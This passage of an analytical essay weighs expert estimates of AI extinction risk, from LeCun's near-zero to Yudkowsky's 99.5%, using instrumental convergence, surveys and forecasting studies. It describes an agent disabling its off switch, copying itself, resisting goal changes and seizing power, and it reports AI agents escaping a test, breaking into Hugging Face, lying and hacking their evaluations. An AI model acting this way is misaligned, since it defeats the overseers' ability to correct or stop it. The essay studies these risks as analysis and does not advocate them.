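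Later evidence has weakened this step. Chatbots could answer the table question within about a year. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but current models check their work and backtrack. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune reports that even Altman hadn't expected this so soon. If errors accumulated as the formula assumes, they should have ruined a long mathematical proof.

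LeCun can still point out that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Hassabis made a similar point in January, when he said that AI still couldn't come up with new hypotheses and that one or two ingredients might be missing. Scribner also cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. But even if LeCun is right that language models will stall, that only supports a later date for human-level AI. He expects other designs to reach it, and he founded a company, AMI Labs, to build them. If superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, an overall risk below 0.01% requires the risk once it arrives to be below 0.02%. His estimate therefore has to rest almost entirely on the other three steps.

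### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with a drive for power. Humans seek dominance because they evolved as social animals that competed for rank. Nobody needs to give an AI that drive, and it won't appear just because the system is intelligent. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are intelligent but mostly solitary and have little interest in dominating others.

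The standard reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is a useful means to almost any goal, so an agent could seek it without valuing it for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it.

Suppose an AI agent has a 90% chance of completing a task if left running, but there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90) if it leaves the switch alone and 90% if it disables the switch. An agent that cares only about the task will disable the switch, whether the task is curing cancer or making coffee. It has similar reasons to acquire money and computing power, make backup copies, and prevent anyone from changing its goals, since a version with different goals wouldn't finish the task. If people are likely to interfere, it also has a reason to take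 power away from them.

The instrumental convergence thesis applies only to an agent that plans ahead, can carry out its plans, and doesn't care enough about leaving people in control. An agent with a one-minute task gains little from seizing a data center, and Amodei thinks a decent trained character could outweigh the incentive to seize power. Instrumental convergence therefore shows that an AI can be unsafe even if it has no wish to dominate, but not that a takeover is likely.

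LeCun debated this argument on Facebook in 2019 with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who often says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without adding safeguards. In the example above, a penalty for touching the switch would be enough if it outweighed 4.5 percentage points of success. With this answer LeCun concedes that the incentive is real, so the dispute becomes whether designers can get the penalties right.

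### Objectives, guardrails and aircraft

In his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposes a system with a world model, which predicts the results of possible sequences of actions. A cost module scores each predicted result, and the system carries out the sequence with the lowest cost. In later talks LeCun added guardrails, which are further costs for things such as hurting people. Because the system has to satisfy them every time it acts, he thinks it would be harder to trick than a language model, which has only learned a tendency to refuse.

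Hard-wired guardrails would be an improvement if they measured the right thing. But a programmer can't simply write down "don't hurt people" as a quantity, so the system would probably have to learn much of it from examples. Its measure of harm could then fail in unfamiliar situations, as alignment training can. A planner that searches millions of possible actions is also good at finding the few harmful ones that score as harmless on a flawed measure. Another drawback is that LeCun's machine is meant to pursue a single objective consistently, whereas Amodei doubts the pessimists partly because current models don't.

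Finally, he argues that engineers will solve such problems as they arise. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he compared worrying about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930, before the turbojet existed, how to make one safe. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. He is right that making a machine safe is hard before anyone knows how it works, and AI developers do learn from failures. Altman describes the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test in July as the company's biggest wake-up call and wants companies to investigate serious accidents more openly.

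Aviation became safe because investigators could study each crash while other aircraft kept flying, but nobody could study an extinction afterward. Learning from failures works for AI only if small failures come first and resemble the large one, and a system that recognizes tests might behave well until people can no longer stop it. Experience also can't yet support a figure as low as LeCun's. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.01%, engineers need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Airlines make that many flights in less than a day, but superintelligence has no trial record because nobody has operated one yet.

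LeCun could treat his last three steps as layers of protection: AI wouldn't seek power, guardrails would stop it if it did, and engineers would catch whatever got through. If each layer failed 5% of the time, the total risk would be about 0.0125%. At 20% each, it would be 0.8%. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, but one mistaken belief about how AI works could defeat all three at once. If LeCun allows a 1% chance that his whole account is wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, that alone gives a p(doom) of 0.1%, ten times his 2024 ceiling. His arguments are good reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but they can't justify an estimate that leaves so little room for error.

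### Whether skeptics simply don't know the arguments

Some people suspect that researchers dismiss the risk because they haven't studied it. Severin Field, then a fellow at a Cambridge AI safety program, tested this in his 2025 survey. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, about two thirds of them from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, then gave their views on nine statements about AI before and after a short reading.

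Field found that one group of respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and another saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The least concerned respondents tended to be the least familiar with safety concepts. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Overall, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought these risks were generally overstated. Only 27% thought existing methods could produce AI better than the best human scientists at research, so the first step in LeCun's argument was a common view.

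The correlations are modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, rather than the reverse. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through his own fellowship program, and they presumably chose that work because they were already concerned. Randomly assigning readings was a better test of cause and effect. None of the readings clearly changed people's minds, though a five-minute excerpt is a weak treatment.

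Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the worried group is right. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it. A skeptic could also use Field's data to argue the opposite, since the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine learning. And we can't infer much about LeCun from an average, since he was debating instrumental convergence with Russell and Bengio six years before the survey appeared. He has heard the replies to his argument, so if he is wrong, it is because one of its steps fails.

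## Testing the explanations for the gap with Yudkowsky's near-certainty

Yudkowsky told a *New York Times* reporter, without attaching any condition, that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. His book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI. The *Times* profile quotes this conditional claim a few lines after the 99.5% figure, in the excerpt that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted.

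Read literally, the remark leaves less than a 0.5% chance for every other outcome, including a worldwide ban and the reporter dying of old age first. Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded that pessimistic. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) cites an April Fool's Day 2022 post, ostensibly a joke, in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". But he and Soares now campaign for a treaty to halt the research, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, writes that "we predict conditional doom, but also conditional hope". Both the 99.5% and the looser "above 95%" in published lists make most sense as conditional estimates.

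### How the argument runs

The argument begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Nobody can work out from the finished numbers everything the model will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say AI is "grown, not crafted" and compare its makers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behavior.

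They infer that training doesn't settle what an AI will want, because many different goals can produce the same good behavior in training. Evolution, for example, selected our ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet we like ice cream and invented contraception. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an edited version of Yudkowsky's 2022 list of difficulties, adds that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but an AI with the wrong goal can score perfectly as long as that goal happens to favor good behavior in the training cases. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much better than its good behavior does.

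Yudkowsky thinks few of the goals an AI might end up with would leave humans alive, because instrumental convergence would bring a superintelligence into conflict with people. He and Soares expect it to win such a conflict as easily as a modern army would beat cavalry from 1825. Developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but nobody would be left to correct the first failure of a system able to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having only one try. He expects that researchers would solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries.

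Critics mostly attack the middle of the argument. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause it, test the results and make changes. The pseudonymous blogger segyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, objects to arguments from the number of bad possibilities. Such arguments would also seem to rule out a phone's autocorrect, which finds a sensible word among a vast number of wrong ones because it doesn't choose at random. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post named after the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, isn't sure that an AI's goals are independent of its intelligence in practice. He also suspects that an AI trying to build self-replicating nanotechnology would run into practical bottlenecks.

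None of these objections refutes the argument, and Aaronson wants governments to be more cautious. But a 99.5% estimate leaves at most a 0.5% chance that any objection, including those nobody has thought of yet, is right in a way that saves us.

### Why he thinks ignorance makes doom more likely

Yudkowsky thinks that our ignorance about superintelligence favors doom, whereas many people feel that it should put our estimates somewhere in the middle. His reason is that few of the possible outcomes include human survival. Similarly, someone who doesn't know the code to a four-digit lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it on the first try, not a 50% chance. Yudkowsky's own illustration is a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple methods that really work. He thinks we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months with that textbook, but that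 without it we have to rely on fragile methods and have no room for a serious mistake.

He also sees little middle ground between failure and success. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that anyone who could make a powerful AI less than roughly certain to kill everybody could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. If that is right, someone who gives a 50% estimate is unsure whether researchers will master alignment in time, rather than expecting a half-aligned AI. Yudkowsky is confident that researchers won't master it in time.

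The comparison with a lock works only if the target is small, and nobody knows how small it is. If there is a 10% chance that the target is wide enough for ordinary training to hit it half the time, that alone gives humanity a 5% chance of survival. To reach a 99.5% chance of doom, Yudkowsky would have to put the chance of such a wide target at no more than 1%. Not knowing the target's size can't justify such a confident claim about how hard alignment is.

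CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses a die to show how ignorance affects an estimate. In its example, we know that one side has a star and two don't, but we don't know about the other three. The chance of rolling a star is then somewhere between one in six and four in six. Not knowing widens the range of reasonable answers without favoring the middle or the top.

Another source of Yudkowsky's confidence is MIRI's many years of looking for solutions without finding any, which Harms says led to its pessimism. Paul Christiano finds this unconvincing. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he replies that society has spent very little effort on alignment so far, and that MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve.

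### Whether low estimates come from multiplying stages

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky criticizes one way of reaching a low estimate, which is to split an outcome into stages and multiply their probabilities. His example is from the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each one, or about a 2% chance of clearing them all (0.5⁶ = 0.016). By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had cleared four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, while prediction markets implied 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

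The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened. Yudkowsky argues that people don't update enough when they imagine this. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely.

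Harms applies this to a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book and put the risk at 2.6%. The blogger's estimate has five stages:

| Stage | Blogger's probability | With linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AI that could seize power | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training fails to align it | 30% | 30% |
| Better methods fail too | 30% | 70% |
| Nobody stops it after a near miss | 40% | 70% |
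| It is able to defeat humanity | 80% | 80% |
| Catastrophe | 2.6% | 10.6% |

The blogger says he allowed for the earlier stages in each estimate. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so better methods are more likely to fail as well. If we raise two of the probabilities for this reason, as in the right-hand column, the total quadruples but is still far below 99.5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from a disagreement about AI in the second row, where the blogger says 30% and Yudkowsky would say nearly 100%.

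Yudkowsky's case needs several premises too. If each of the four steps in his argument has a 95% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a probability of 81%. To reach 99.5%, the steps must average almost 99.9%. Soares gave figures for a similar argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, his response to a 2021 report in which the researcher Joe Carlsmith put the risk by 2070 at about 5%. Soares gave Carlsmith's three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. If we assume the first premise, that the technology arrives by 2070, his estimate rises to about 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. That is far below the 199 to 1 implied by Yudkowsky's 99.5%, although Soares thought his quick numbers were probably too low.

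Soares answers that survival needs several things to go right as well. Someone might say that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture, give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and multiply them to get a 22.5% chance of survival. Harms makes the same point by supposing a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, which gives a 63% chance of doom over the century. Carlsmith replies that survival doesn't require all three of Soares's conditions, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He thinks we have to look at how far each argument depends on separate claims.

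Multiplying the probabilities of stages can therefore explain some very low estimates, but not the moderate ones from Amodei, Hinton and Bengio, because only Bengio multiplied probabilities, and he used just three.

### Whether moderates defer too much

A moderate estimate could also come from deferring to colleagues who haven't examined the problem. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that many of his reasons aren't widely understood, even among researchers who warn of extinction. Hinton's public figure fits this explanation, since he set it below his own estimate because other people disagreed.

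The mathematician Timothy Gowers is a good example of what Yudkowsky complains about. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admits that until recently his objections were the kind that make people who have studied the subject roll their eyes. He offered little else in a three-hour recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. But Gowers also shows why deference can be reasonable. He began to study the question because he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought about it much less than about climate change. He liked the book more than he had expected to, and is still too uncertain to argue for any particular position.

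The philosophical paper *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recommends that people in a disagreement reflect on their own fallibility and adjust their probabilities. It cites Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree. Real people start from different assumptions, so the theorem doesn't establish how far Yudkowsky should adjust his estimate. He could reasonably ignore critics who haven't read the relevant work.

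It is harder for Yudkowsky to ignore people who know his arguments well. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* lists several such specialists' estimates from 2023. Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, accepted a range of 10% to 90%. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said 70%, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said above 80%. Kokotajlo and Hendrycks are hardly deferring to the optimists, but the odds at 70% are still about 85 times lower than at 99.5%.

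Hearing the case in person seems to have a similar limit. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard talk and discussion about the book. Afterward, the median estimate among 89 attendees was a 70% risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. The estimate may be so high because worried people were more likely to attend. Harms himself thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake.

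Deference therefore explains only part of the gap.

### Whether company interests explain the gap

Harms complains that many leaders of AI companies are reckless and care more about engagement and profit than about careful training. Such leaders would have a motive to play down the danger. Yudkowsky extends the suspicion to safety researchers, saying that most of them choose problems they can appear to succeed at.

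Company interests don't seem to explain most of the gap, because people with no company to protect aren't much closer to Yudkowsky than Amodei is. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and his public estimate is still no higher than Amodei's. Bengio, who runs a nonprofit, said 20%. Company interests might still explain Altman's "very low".

Other critics accuse Anthropic of the opposite. When Hubinger said that the risk was above 10%, many people took it for fear marketing, according to Axios, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A frightening number can make a product sound powerful, but it can also invite regulation, so we can't tell from the motive alone whether a chief executive would raise or lower his estimate. Yudkowsky has interests too, including a book to sell and a reputation built on this warning.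 Such interests are a good reason to check someone's arguments, but we can't use them to work out the right probability.

### Whether people will notice errors in time

Yudkowsky also thinks that moderates count on noticing and correcting errors before they become fatal. He expects many of the worst problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its makers, to appear only in very capable systems. If this deception first appears when a typical alignment problem does, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see.

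Christiano agrees that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of treating this as if it meant nobody can learn anything from failures before that try. He argues that researchers can deliberately create deception in weaker systems and study it. Later problems will matter only if researchers solve deception, and they can then go on to study those. Christiano also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it can overpower humanity. He argues that because training rewards impressive work, it should weed out systems that hide their abilities while they wait for a chance to strike.

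Christiano thinks these hopes give humanity several separate ways to survive. Five independent ones, each with a 10% chance of working, would give about a 41% chance that at least one works. That calculation has the same weakness as the blogger's, because the hopes might all fail for the same reason. Christiano also concedes that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time, and that a takeover could be abrupt.

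Events in 2026 support both men. Kraus had criticized the book's fictional takeover because the AI's builders do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that a rogue AI caused the disasters. In reality, people noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slowdown. But Lindsey's finding that alignment training often generalizes poorly suggests that developers still can't reliably fix the problem, even when they notice it.

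Christiano has become more pessimistic. Axios reported that when he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September 2026, he wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment becomes more reliable before anyone builds it. That is close to Yudkowsky's conditional claim. He added that most people "could die", which is much weaker than saying that everyone will.

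### Objections to any estimate near 100%

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, has argued against estimates under 10% or over 90%. In odds, Yudkowsky's 99.5% is about 22 times the upper limit of 9 to 1, and LeCun's 0.01% is about 1/1,100 of the lower limit.

Such limits can't apply to every question, since we can be far more than 90% sure that a lottery ticket will lose. They make sense here because there are serious arguments on both sides that nobody has been able to test. Yudkowsky partly answers this in his essay on multiple stages, where he warns that people who have read a lot about overconfidence become afraid of high probabilities even when these are correct. In his example, for the markets' 74% to be right, Trump needed about a 90% chance at one of his last hurdles and 80% at the other. But traders in those markets could use delegate counts, and nobody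 has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster is mixed. In 1999, when he was about 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology to arrive no later than 2010 and to destroy humanity by default. He has since disowned everything he wrote before 2002, which is a fair answer to criticism of a forecast he made so young. But his current prediction, like the old one, rests on a theoretical argument that a technology will arrive suddenly and be fatal. Christiano mentions two other mistakes. Yudkowsky bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and he expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry.

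Aaronson points out that AI systems now lie to people in pursuit of a goal and hack the tests that evaluate them, as Yudkowsky warned decades ago. He compares dwelling on Yudkowsky's errors to nitpicking what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament in the 1930s. Yudkowsky's successes are a good reason to take his warnings seriously. But to justify 99.5% confidence, a forecaster should be wrong only once in 200 such forecasts, and nobody has a record like that on questions of this kind.

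### What eight weeks of debate changed

If the gap came mainly from misunderstanding, a long enough discussion should narrow it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, and published the findings in 2024 as *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues). Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

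| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Measured by odds, the gap shrank from a factor of about 330 to about 210, and many participants said something other than the debate had changed their minds. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the gap.

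Both groups put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at about 90%. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics also tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups' estimates for a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

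Even the concerned group's final odds were about 800 times lower than Yudkowsky's, so by that measure the group was closer to the skeptics than to him. Allowing for the small chance that powerful AI doesn't arrive by 2100 makes little difference.

The study is dated because the AI systems of early 2023 were far weaker than today's. The skeptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities could change their minds, such as a METR finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face break-in is at least that general kind of evidence, but the institute doesn't seem to have reconvened the two groups to see whether their views have changed.

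The Forecasting Research Institute's later work bears on the dispute only indirectly. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well, so their short-term record gives us little reason to trust one group over the other about 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months, but a larger impact need not mean a higher risk of extinction. In its next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of the world's population.
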